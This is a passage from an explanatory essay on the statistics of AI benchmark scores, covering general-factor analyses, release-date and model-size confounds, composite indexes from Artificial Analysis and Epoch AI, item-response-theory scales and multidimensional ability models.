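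Researchers also disagree about how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, compares the real data with a table of random numbers of the same size and keeps only components with more variance than chance would usually produce. In Zhu's data, where each benchmark has a variance of 1, the first component had a variance of 9.53, above the cut-off of 1.79 from random data. The second had a variance of 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor.

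*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its scores came from Artificial Analysis too, so it is not a fully independent confirmation. Zhu's review of earlier work includes a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three factors in 29 models and 27 tasks, and a 2026 study by Aviya Maimon and colleagues that found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule for keeping factors, and a larger and more varied set of tests leaves room for more of them. We therefore can't treat the number of factors as a count of models' abilities.

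### How progress over time produces a correlation

Scores on two tasks can be highly correlated even if, within each generation of AI models, the model that is better at one task is always worse at the other. Suppose there are four generations, numbered $g$ = 1 to 4, with two models in each. Model A scores $20g+5$ in mathematics and $20g-5$ in coding, while Model B scores $20g-5$ in mathematics and $20g+5$ in coding.

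| Generation | A: mathematics | A: coding | B: mathematics | B: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 45 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| 3 | 65 | 55 | 55 | 65 |
| 4 | 85 | 75 | 75 | 85 |

Both subjects have an average of 50 over the eight models. The differences between generations contribute 500 to the variance of each subject and 500 to their covariance, which is the average of the products in the top of the correlation formula. The differences within a generation add another 25 to each variance but take 25 away from the covariance. The correlation across all eight models is therefore

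$$r = \frac{500-25}{500+25} \approx 0.90$$

Within any one generation, the correlation between benchmark scores is −1. A principal component analysis of the whole table would give a first component with 95% of the variance, which could easily mislead readers into thinking that the models differ only in overall capability.

That conclusion would be right about models from different generations, because every model in generation 4 is better at both subjects than every model in generation 1. But people mostly use leaderboards to choose among models available at the same time. A buyer in generation 4 who picked the model with the higher mathematics score would get the model that is worse at programming, even though the correlation between the two scores is 0.90.

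Real data mix the two kinds of difference. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Another of its benchmarks, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for rankings to differ.

Krakauer tried to separate progress over time from differences between models released around the same time. He analyzed 19 models' scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with a typical 40% to 60% in tests of people. Unlike people, though, models come in generations that engineers design to beat the previous one. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time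 and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance, and the mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.71.

So in his data, models that scored high for their release date in one subject usually did so in the others too, unlike in the example with four generations. He also separately analysed two groups of seven models, each from a period short enough that little progress could occur within it. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from April to September 2024.

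Krakauer reads this fall as a sign that companies had begun to specialise. With seven models per period, it could equally be noise. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and saturation would lower the correlations even without specialisation.

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is also weak. When he subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and he took this to mean that models trade some abilities for others. But the component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so after the subtraction each model's five scores add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have a mean correlation of exactly −0.25, whether or not models trade abilities. The pattern among the pairs may still be informative, since competition mathematics and science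 stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming. But his permutation tests, a form of parallel analysis, did not confirm a second component in any of his samples.

Zhu made the same kind of adjustment for newer models. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor ($R^2$ = 0.505). Before the adjustment, that factor made up 74.5% of the common variance (the variance that benchmarks share) in a three-factor analysis. A single factor would make up all of it by definition. After Zhu removed the release-date trend from every benchmark, the share fell to 59.6%.

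The fall of 14.9 points is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no fall. Zhu had decided before the analysis that a fall of at least 15 points would support the hypothesis, and reported that the result fell short of that threshold. When the analysis used only one entry per model instead of several reasoning settings, 89 models remained and the fall was 24.1 points. These results don't settle how much of the general factor is progress over time, but that does not seem to be the whole explanation, because parallel analysis still kept one factor after the adjustment.

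Release date is a crude variable to adjust for. Newer models have better training data, better methods and usually more computing power, so removing the trend also removes real gains in ability. The adjustment makes sense for a buyer who wants to know whether a model's lead over current rivals will carry over to other work, but less so for someone who wants to know how far AI has come since 2023.

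### Large models and small ones

Differences in model size can also make scores rise together, even among models released in the same month. A company may offer a large, expensive model and a small, cheap one, and the large one will usually do better on nearly everything.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined this in a much larger sample of 4,395 models, using 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. The sets cover skills such as detecting sarcasm, reading logical formulas and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The mean correlation between scores on two sets was 0.64, but pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. The highest correlation was between two sets that both involve looking up the properties of listed objects.

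Kearns then fitted a curve for each set that predicted a model's score from its size (its number of weights), allowing for marks gained by guessing. When he correlated the gaps between actual and predicted scores, the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tests, but a model that does unusually well for its size on one test still tends to do so on others.

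A plain factor analysis of the same scores gave a leading factor that explained 72% of the common variance and correlated moderately with model size ($R^2$ = 0.474). Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for size. He proposes a model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. In that model, two factors explaining 41% and 36% replace the dominant one.

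However, Kearns had also rescaled the scores to correct for guessing and stretch out differences near the top and bottom of the range. He got nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, when he used the rescaled scores without including size. The rescaling broke up the dominant factor, so the breakup isn't evidence about size. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling instead raised the leading factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. How dominant a general factor looks evidently depends a good deal on choices such as rescaling, which most leaderboard readers don't hear about.

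Kearns also tested his model's predictions on sets of questions he had withheld. Its average error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method using principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Predicting a benchmark from the others

A good way to check what a single average misses is to leave one benchmark out of it and then try to predict models' scores on that benchmark. If the average predicts those scores well, the benchmark adds little for comparing models. If several numbers per model predict them better, the average leaves out useful information.

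Zhu focused mainly on four benchmarks that imitate paid work: Terminal-Bench; GDPval, in which judges compare systems' work on professional tasks; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which test how well a system uses tools and follows a company's procedures. Buyers might want to know whether these benchmarks measure anything that an ordinary intelligence score does not.

Under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded mainly on the same one, but so did a test of broad factual knowledge that penalises invented answers. That test's loading of 0.69 was higher than those of two of the work benchmarks, so "economic" would be a poor name for the factor.

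The predictive test worked as follows. Zhu set aside one benchmark, say GDPval, and summarised the other eleven in two ways, as a single average and as scores on three factors. A statistical learner used four fifths of the configurations to relate each summary to GDPval, then predicted GDPval for the remaining fifth. Zhu repeated this until every configuration had a prediction, calculating the factors afresh each time so that no information leaked from the configurations being predicted. The measure of success was the difference in mean squared error (MSE):

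$$\Delta\text{MSE} = \text{MSE}_{\text{single index}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{several factors}}$$

A positive value means that several factors predicted better than the single index. With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large coefficients, the average difference over the four work benchmarks was +0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The single index explained 77% of the variation in the withheld scores and three factors explained 81%, so the extra factors explained about a sixth of the remaining variation. The gain was clear on three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

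Learners built from decision trees, which predict by applying many branching rules instead of a weighted sum, gave the opposite result.

| Learner | Average ΔMSE on the four work benchmarks | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | +0.037 | Several factors |
| Elastic net (also linear) | +0.036 | Several factors |
| Random forest (trees) | −0.23 | Single index |
| Gradient boosting (trees) | −0.18 | Single index |

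Zhu reasonably gives more weight to the linear results, because the tree methods predicted worse even from the single index, and worse still with three inputs and only 96 configurations to learn from. But the analysis plan didn't specify which learner's results would settle the question, and Zhu picked ridge regression because it had the lowest error. That choice favours the conclusion that one index isn't enough, so the result needs repeating on another leaderboard.

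The test also leaves it unclear what the extra factors contain. When Zhu withheld one version of Terminal-Bench, another version remained among the eleven predictors. Three factors can give more weight to such a similar benchmark than a plain average can, so some of the gain may only reflect the similarity between benchmarks. Withholding all four work benchmarks together would have been a harder test, which Zhu acknowledges not having run. The gain also wasn't specific to paid work, since it averaged 0.048 with ridge regression on the eight other benchmarks, slightly more than on the four work benchmarks.

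Zhu's leading factor alone explained only 11% of the variation in the withheld work benchmarks, compared with 77% for the plain average. A factor that captured general ability should have come close to the average. Zhu notes that the fitting method determines the leading direction only weakly in these data, which is a reason to trust the plain average more than the fitted factor.

### One ability or many

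Burnham's post for Epoch AI sets out two explanations for the large first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and improving one requires completely different work from improving another. Scores still rise together in this world because customers want models that can do everything, so developers fund work on all of these abilities.

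Both accounts have precedents. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent account. When developers first trained large language models to predict the next word of ordinary web text, the models overtook specialised systems at one language task after another, as we would expect under the deep account. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either account, so we can't tell which is right from a larger or cleaner correlation table.

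Another possible explanation comes from psychology, and Krakauer traces it to a 1916 paper by Godfrey Thomson. Each test may draw on many small skills, and scores on two tests will correlate if the tests use some of the same ones. Suppose that two benchmarks each depend equally on 100 independent skills and share 70 of them. Their scores will have a correlation of 0.7, even though no general ability exists. For a language model, the shared skills might include understanding instructions, keeping track of a long text and noticing its own mistakes. Improving these would help on many benchmarks but not on a task that needed none of them.

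Burnham's evidence comes from the second component in his analysis. It has positive weights on benchmarks of office work, computer control and building factories in a video game, and negative weights on video understanding, physical prediction from images and the hardest mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness" after a colleague looked at the models and said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

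This fits the contingent account, because Anthropic had focused on models as programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Burnham calls it only a bit of evidence. The component was barely larger than chance would produce. His method of filling gaps in the data may also have exaggerated it, since the entries most similar to one Claude model are likely to be other Claude models. A second component would also be unsurprising if the deep account were mostly right, because developers could still improve some skills more than others.

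Developers' spending might be better evidence. They buy large amounts of specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, and they would have less reason to do so if improving one ability improved them all. But they might buy many kinds of data because practice in one area carries over to others.

Burnham suggests testing this more directly by finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether scores on it follow the first component. If the correlation between benchmarks reflects a deep general ability, they should do so immediately. If it is contingent on what developers choose to work on, the correlation should start low and rise only once they begin to work on that kind of task. Outsiders can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual, because they don't know what the models saw in training. Benchmarks that the best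 models fail also attract more attention than those they do well on, so a collection of famous "unusual" benchmarks would make AI look narrower than it is.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. The tests involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average score on eleven standard benchmarks. But for the pattern test with images, the correlation was only 0.09.

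The correlation of 0.86 favours the deep account, or at least a large stock of common skills, since few developers can have tried to make their models better at sorting cards. Models also improved on Epoch AI's puzzles from an undisclosed game, which supports the same conclusion. The correlation of 0.09 suggests that reasoning about images is partly separate, which agrees with the negative weights on vision in Burnham's second component. But with only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97, and the 0.09 is even less certain. The psychological tests are also famous, so descriptions of them are probably in the training data.

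Researchers inside a company could test the deep account by training copies of one model on a single kind of task and measuring how their scores on other tasks change. If training on programming raised law and chemistry scores almost as much as programming scores, that would be strong evidence for the deep account. Leaderboards can't provide this evidence because finished models differ in too many ways at once.

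The reason scores rise together affects how well a high average score predicts performance on new tasks. If one ability explains the scores, a model that leads on a dozen benchmarks should also lead on work that nobody has tested. If developers trained each ability separately, the lead covers only the abilities they trained, and customers with unusual needs should test the model themselves. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can train for, so he expects broad improvement even in the second case. That improvement would last only as long as investment continued, because every gain on every benchmark would require spending.

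## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Because scores on different benchmarks rise together, one number can summarise many of them. Artificial Analysis publishes a weighted average of each model's scores. Epoch AI publishes an index based on a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Both methods involve choices that affect which model ranks first and how fast AI seems to be improving.

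### A weighted average

If $s_j$ is a model's score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that benchmark, the index is

$$I = \sum_j w_j s_j \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from November 2026, lists nine benchmarks. They fall into four categories that each make up a quarter of the index.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
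|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects with many source files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Routine work across several business applications | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 10% |
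| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific jobs on the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt (hard subset) | Research problems in physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, and not inventing answers | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 10% |

The weights are judgements about what matters, and they determine how much a gain in one skill counts relative to a gain in another. The CritPt subset has 40 problems, so a model that reliably solves one more of them gains 0.25 points on the index. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, and the share answered correctly makes up 10% of the index, so a model would have to answer 75 more of them correctly to gain the same 0.25 points from accuracy.

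Some benchmark scores aren't percentages and have to be converted before they can be averaged. On AA-Briefcase, part of the grading consists of AI judges comparing two systems' work, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. It sets the rating of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a medium reasoning setting, to 1000. To include a rating in the average, it calculates (Elo − 500)/2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1000 becomes 0.25, and at the benchmark's official weight of 15%, another 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1000 instead of 2000 would make gaps between models on AA-Briefcase count twice as much without changing the official weight.

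The same thing happens with ordinary percentages. Suppose two benchmarks have equal weight, and models score between 88% and 92% on one and between 20% and 70% on the other. The second will decide most of the ranking. A benchmark therefore loses influence on the ranking as it becomes saturated, even if its weight stays the same.

### What one number hides

Suppose model A scores 90, 50 and 70 on three benchmarks, while model B scores 70 on all three. Which is better depends on how we combine the scores.

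| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| Mean with the first benchmark counted twice | 75 | 70 | A |
| Geometric mean | 68.0 | 70 | B |
| Worst score | 50 | 70 | B |

The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. For scores of 90, 50 and 70, it is $\sqrt[3]{90 \times 50 \times 70} \approx 68.0$. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores, whereas in a plain mean 20 extra points on one benchmark make up for 20 missing points on another.

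The right rule depends on how someone will use the model. If a job has one step for each of the three skills and fails when any step fails, the chances of success multiply. With the scores treated as independent probabilities, A would finish the job 31.5% of the time and B 34.3%, the same order as the geometric mean gives. Someone who can choose a model for each task would use A for the first kind and B for the second, and wouldn't need an average. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, which is a practical problem because several hard benchmarks started out with many models at or near zero.

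Raschka (2026) breaks version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index down by category. In his data from early November 2026, Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total but suit quite different customers. However, the category scores don't show that Mistral Large 4 is three times as good at knowledge work as at science, because the science tests may be harder, and a weighted average can't separate that from a weakness in the model.

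How much the weights matter also depends on the model. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis published six indexes for particular industries that weight benchmarks by how often each industry needs a skill. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, the same model came first in all six, but the order below it changed considerably between industries. Changing the positive weights can reverse the order of two models if each beats the other on at least one benchmark, but not if one model beats the other on all of them.

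### New versions of the same index

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. It replaces benchmarks that no longer separate the best models, and it has been moving towards private tests that developers can't prepare for. In June, it removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because of saturation (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and in September it removed GPQA Diamond for the same reason.

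The new benchmarks are usually harder, so scores fall. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports a top score of 50 on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. Since then the top score has gone up and down for two unrelated reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Top score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | 50 | GPT-5.2 |
| Early June | 4.0 | 64.9 | Claude Fable 5 |
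| Mid-June | 4.1 | 60 | Claude Fable 5 |
| August | 4.1.1 | 63 | Claude Opus 5 |
| October | 5.0 | 58 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave Claude Fable 5's first score as 64.9. About a week later, the model's score was almost five points lower because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests and weights. Comparing the 64.9 with Claude Opus 5's 63 in August would have put the two models in the wrong order, since Opus 5 led the ranking when both were scored on the same version. Small updates can also change scores. In August, scores rose slightly after Artificial Analysis changed the AI models that grade some answers and the version of one benchmark.

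Version 5.0 changed more than any other version that year. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports that 60% of the weight now rests on private tests or hidden answers. The best model's lead over the best open model (one that anyone can download and run) grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 takes this as a sign that public questions had inflated the open models' scores. That may well be right, but version 5.0 also put much more weight on long practical tasks, which open models may be worse at. Comparing results on public and private questions of the same kind would separate the two explanations.

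The 12-point gap also depends on which models count as open. The open model in that comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but its developer had not yet released it for download. The best models that people could download scored 32, which put them 26 points behind.

No model led on all nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led on three, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on both science benchmarks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A single model's total can also vary widely with its effort setting. Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04.

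Scores from one version are comparable, but they can't show progress over several years. To measure that, Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which puts models released years apart on one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing that is also the basis of Epoch AI's index.

### Estimating capability and difficulty together

Item response theory estimates people's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same set of answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks, and their method became the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

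$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, the predictions are as follows.

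| $C - D$ | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 98.2% |

Under this equation, a model whose capability rises from 0 to 1 gains 23 points on the benchmark, but one that rises from 3 to 4 gains only 3 points because the benchmark is nearly saturated. A benchmark with a slope of 2 saturates sooner, and a model one unit above its difficulty already scores 88%.

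A computer program looks for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that make the predictions as close as possible to the actual scores. If $s_{mb}$ is the actual score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, the program minimises

$$\sum_{m,b} \Big(s_{mb} - \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)\Big)^2$$

together with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all the possible combinations. They left out any model with three or fewer scores.

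This method automatically gives little weight to saturated benchmarks, whereas with a weighted average somebody has to notice the saturation and remove the benchmark. With a slope of 1, a small change in $C$ changes the predicted score by $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ times as much. This factor is 0.25 when capability equals difficulty and about 0.018 when capability is 4 units higher. A result on a benchmark near the model's level therefore affects the estimate of its capability about 14 times as much as a result on one it has nearly mastered.

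### Linking models that took different tests

The index can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every slope is 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

1. An old model scores 73.1% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1.
2. A middle model scores 95.3% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 3. It scores 50% on a hard benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 3 as well.
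3. A new model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 73.1%. Its capability is 4.

The new model is 3 units ahead of the old one. The equation also predicts the scores nobody measured, such as 98.2% for the new model on the easy benchmark and about 12% for the old model on the hard one.

The example also shows that the method is fragile when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. If the middle model had scored 98.2% on the easy benchmark instead of 95.3%, its capability would be 4, the hard benchmark's difficulty would be 4, and the new model's capability would be 5. A few faulty questions could cause this difference of about three percentage points, which would move the new model by a whole unit. Real estimates rely on many overlapping models, so one score has much less influence, but a link between two generations of models is still only as reliable as the benchmarks that both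 took and on which neither scored near the top or bottom.

The newest benchmarks are hard to place because most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Faulty tasks also raise the difficulty estimate, because the curve assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If a fifth of the tasks are broken, the missing points count as difficulty.

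The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves $C - D$, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Halving all capabilities and difficulties and doubling every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense in language, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. A value of 150 is therefore meaningful only relative to other values on the scale. All values can also shift slightly when new results are added, even for models that nobody has retested.

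### How well the index predicts

To check their estimates, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, and then predicted the rest. The correspondence was close, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be no better than guessing the average every time. Their line was

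$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, compared with METR's own measurement of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Single benchmarks mostly did worse than the index. Only 18 of the 38 had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median $R^2$ was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but from only about ten models, and a few other benchmarks that beat the index also had very little data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative $R^2$, meaning its predictions were less accurate than using the average for every model. This is surprising for a programming benchmark, because many of METR's tasks involve software.

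An index that combines many tests should be less noisy than any one of them, and these results suggest that it is. They are weaker evidence that the index measures general capability, because progress over time could again explain much of the agreement. A harder test would be to use the index to predict which of several models released in the same month has the longest time horizon. The comparison also covers only the kind of work in METR's tasks.

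The method's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic had focused on code and Google on images. Greg Burnham's second component, "Claudiness", describes the same contrast, but he used essentially the same data, so his result isn't independent confirmation.

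Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. It therefore also publishes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model that scores 160 overall.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no official weights, but the choice of benchmarks still affects how much each skill counts. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would count it roughly twice. A collection with many mathematics tests will therefore favour models that are good at mathematics. They think their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If an average has published weights, readers can at least see the emphasis and change it.

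### Why equal steps may not be equal gains

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The equation does give equal steps a precise meaning. If $p$ is a model's predicted score, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\alpha(C-D)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds of success. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each unit of capability multiplies those odds by about 2.7, whether the model starts from a 50% or 95% success rate.

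But that claim is about benchmark odds, and the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that it doesn't carry over to capability itself. Temperature has a unit, so 20°C to 30°C is the same increase as 30°C to 40°C. Scores on a mathematics test have no such unit, so they can rank pupils but can't show how far apart they are in ability. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but nobody would say 50% better.

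Distances on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on the choice of S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues chose the standard one, but others would fit about as well. On the standard curve, moving from 50% to 73.1% and from 95.3% to 98.2% are both steps of one unit. On the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, the second step is only about 70% as large as the first.

The essay's author considers this a fairly minor problem, because reasonable curves lead to similar overall pictures. A more drastic change of scale exposes a deeper one. Suppose we replace each capability with $A = e^C$ and each difficulty with $B = e^D$. The equation becomes

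$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(\ln A - \ln B)\big)$$

and predicts exactly the same scores. Yet three models at 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one. Steady progress has turned into accelerating progress, and no benchmark result could tell us which scale is right.

Readers of published charts already face this choice. Epoch AI's index has risen roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizons have curved sharply upwards. The formula that connects them contains an exponential, so the two charts largely show the same data on different scales. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. According to the essay, if hours of human work were the true unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. Few people would accept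 that, but rejecting it doesn't show that the index's scale is the correct one.

How much a gain matters also depends on the use. An autopilot that works 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all of its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A system that makes a scientific breakthrough in 1% of attempts could be extremely valuable, and raising that rate to 2% might matter less than reaching 1% did.

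This makes it risky to infer from the index that progress has accelerated. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards, almost twice as fast. Time horizons also began to double more quickly in 2024. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that changes in the benchmarks may also explain the faster rise. Designers aim for tests that separate the current best models, so the tests change as the models improve. The fit can separate improvements in the models from changes in the tests only if every benchmark has an S-curve of the same basic shape, which is doubtful.

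The method Ho and colleagues use to detect acceleration can also give false alarms. On simulated data with no acceleration, it reported acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. The ranking of models is more reliable, because it stays the same under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. A claim that progress doubled in speed needs support from a measure with a natural unit, such as the time or money that a system saves on real work.

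### Several abilities instead of one

If a single number captures capability, we should expect a model with a higher number to score higher on every benchmark. This clearly fails when we compare people with AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI and no better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both results.

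Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker several abilities. In August 2026, a group of researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to four and added human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Their model is essentially

$$\text{score}(m,b) = g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \lambda_{bk} C_{mk} - D_b\Big)$$

Here $C_{mk}$ is test-taker $m$'s level of ability $k$, and $\lambda_{bk}$, which is always positive, is how much benchmark $b$ depends on that ability. The constant $g_b$ is the score from pure guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question.

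An example with two abilities shows how this helps. Suppose that a person's ability is 3 for puzzles and −1 for science, while an AI model's is 0 for puzzles and 3 for science. Suppose also that each benchmark depends on only one ability, with a weight of 1, that the difficulties are 0 and that guessing doesn't help. The person's predicted scores are then 95% on puzzles and 27% on science, and the AI model's are 50% and 95%, so each is ahead on one test.

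Because the abilities are added, a strong one can compensate for a weak one, as in a plain mean. The researchers also tried multiplying separate curves, so that a benchmark requires all of its abilities at once, but that fit did not converge. A compromise between the two versions converged under heavy constraints but made worse predictions.

Even the additive version produced different sets of abilities on repeated runs, because only 6% of the possible scores were available and the average test-taker had about six. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything. They also expected, but did not require, each new release in a family of models to improve on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities, although four of the runs placed the human groups differently.

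The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Questions in chemistry, biology and advanced mathematics | Probably above every human group |
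| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and paid remote work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and common sense | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on the latest models |

The names are too broad for the data. The researchers note that the science result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do research, because the tests reward knowing facts from a whole field. Even people with doctorates in the relevant field scored only 43% on one of the chemistry tests. The agentic comparison relies on a handful of human measurements.

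Four abilities predicted withheld scores much better than one did, and the difference was about 30 times its margin of uncertainty. This is strong evidence against placing people and AI models on a single scale. It is less clear how much four abilities would improve on one for AI models alone, because the data included people, whose strengths are very different from the models'. The assumption that new releases improve matters most where scores are scarce. On the legacy tests, the recent models' estimated level came from that assumption, so the researchers left the ability those tests measure out of their forecasts.

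## Defining families of tests and abilities in advance

The dimensions that factor analysis finds depend on which models took which tests, so a new generation of models or a batch of video benchmarks can change them. Several researchers prefer to decide what a test of general capability should cover before collecting scores. A score then keeps the same meaning when new models arrive. But whoever decides what to cover may leave out important abilities, and correlations between the scores won't reveal what is missing.

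### Batteries, families and worst scores

Chojecki, who objected that benchmarks are narrow, fragmented and static, builds his alternative from batteries. A battery is a collection of tests that a system takes together, with rules for sampling tasks and combining scores. The score of system $\pi$ on battery $B$ is

$$S(\pi; B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_B}[s_\tau(\pi)]$$

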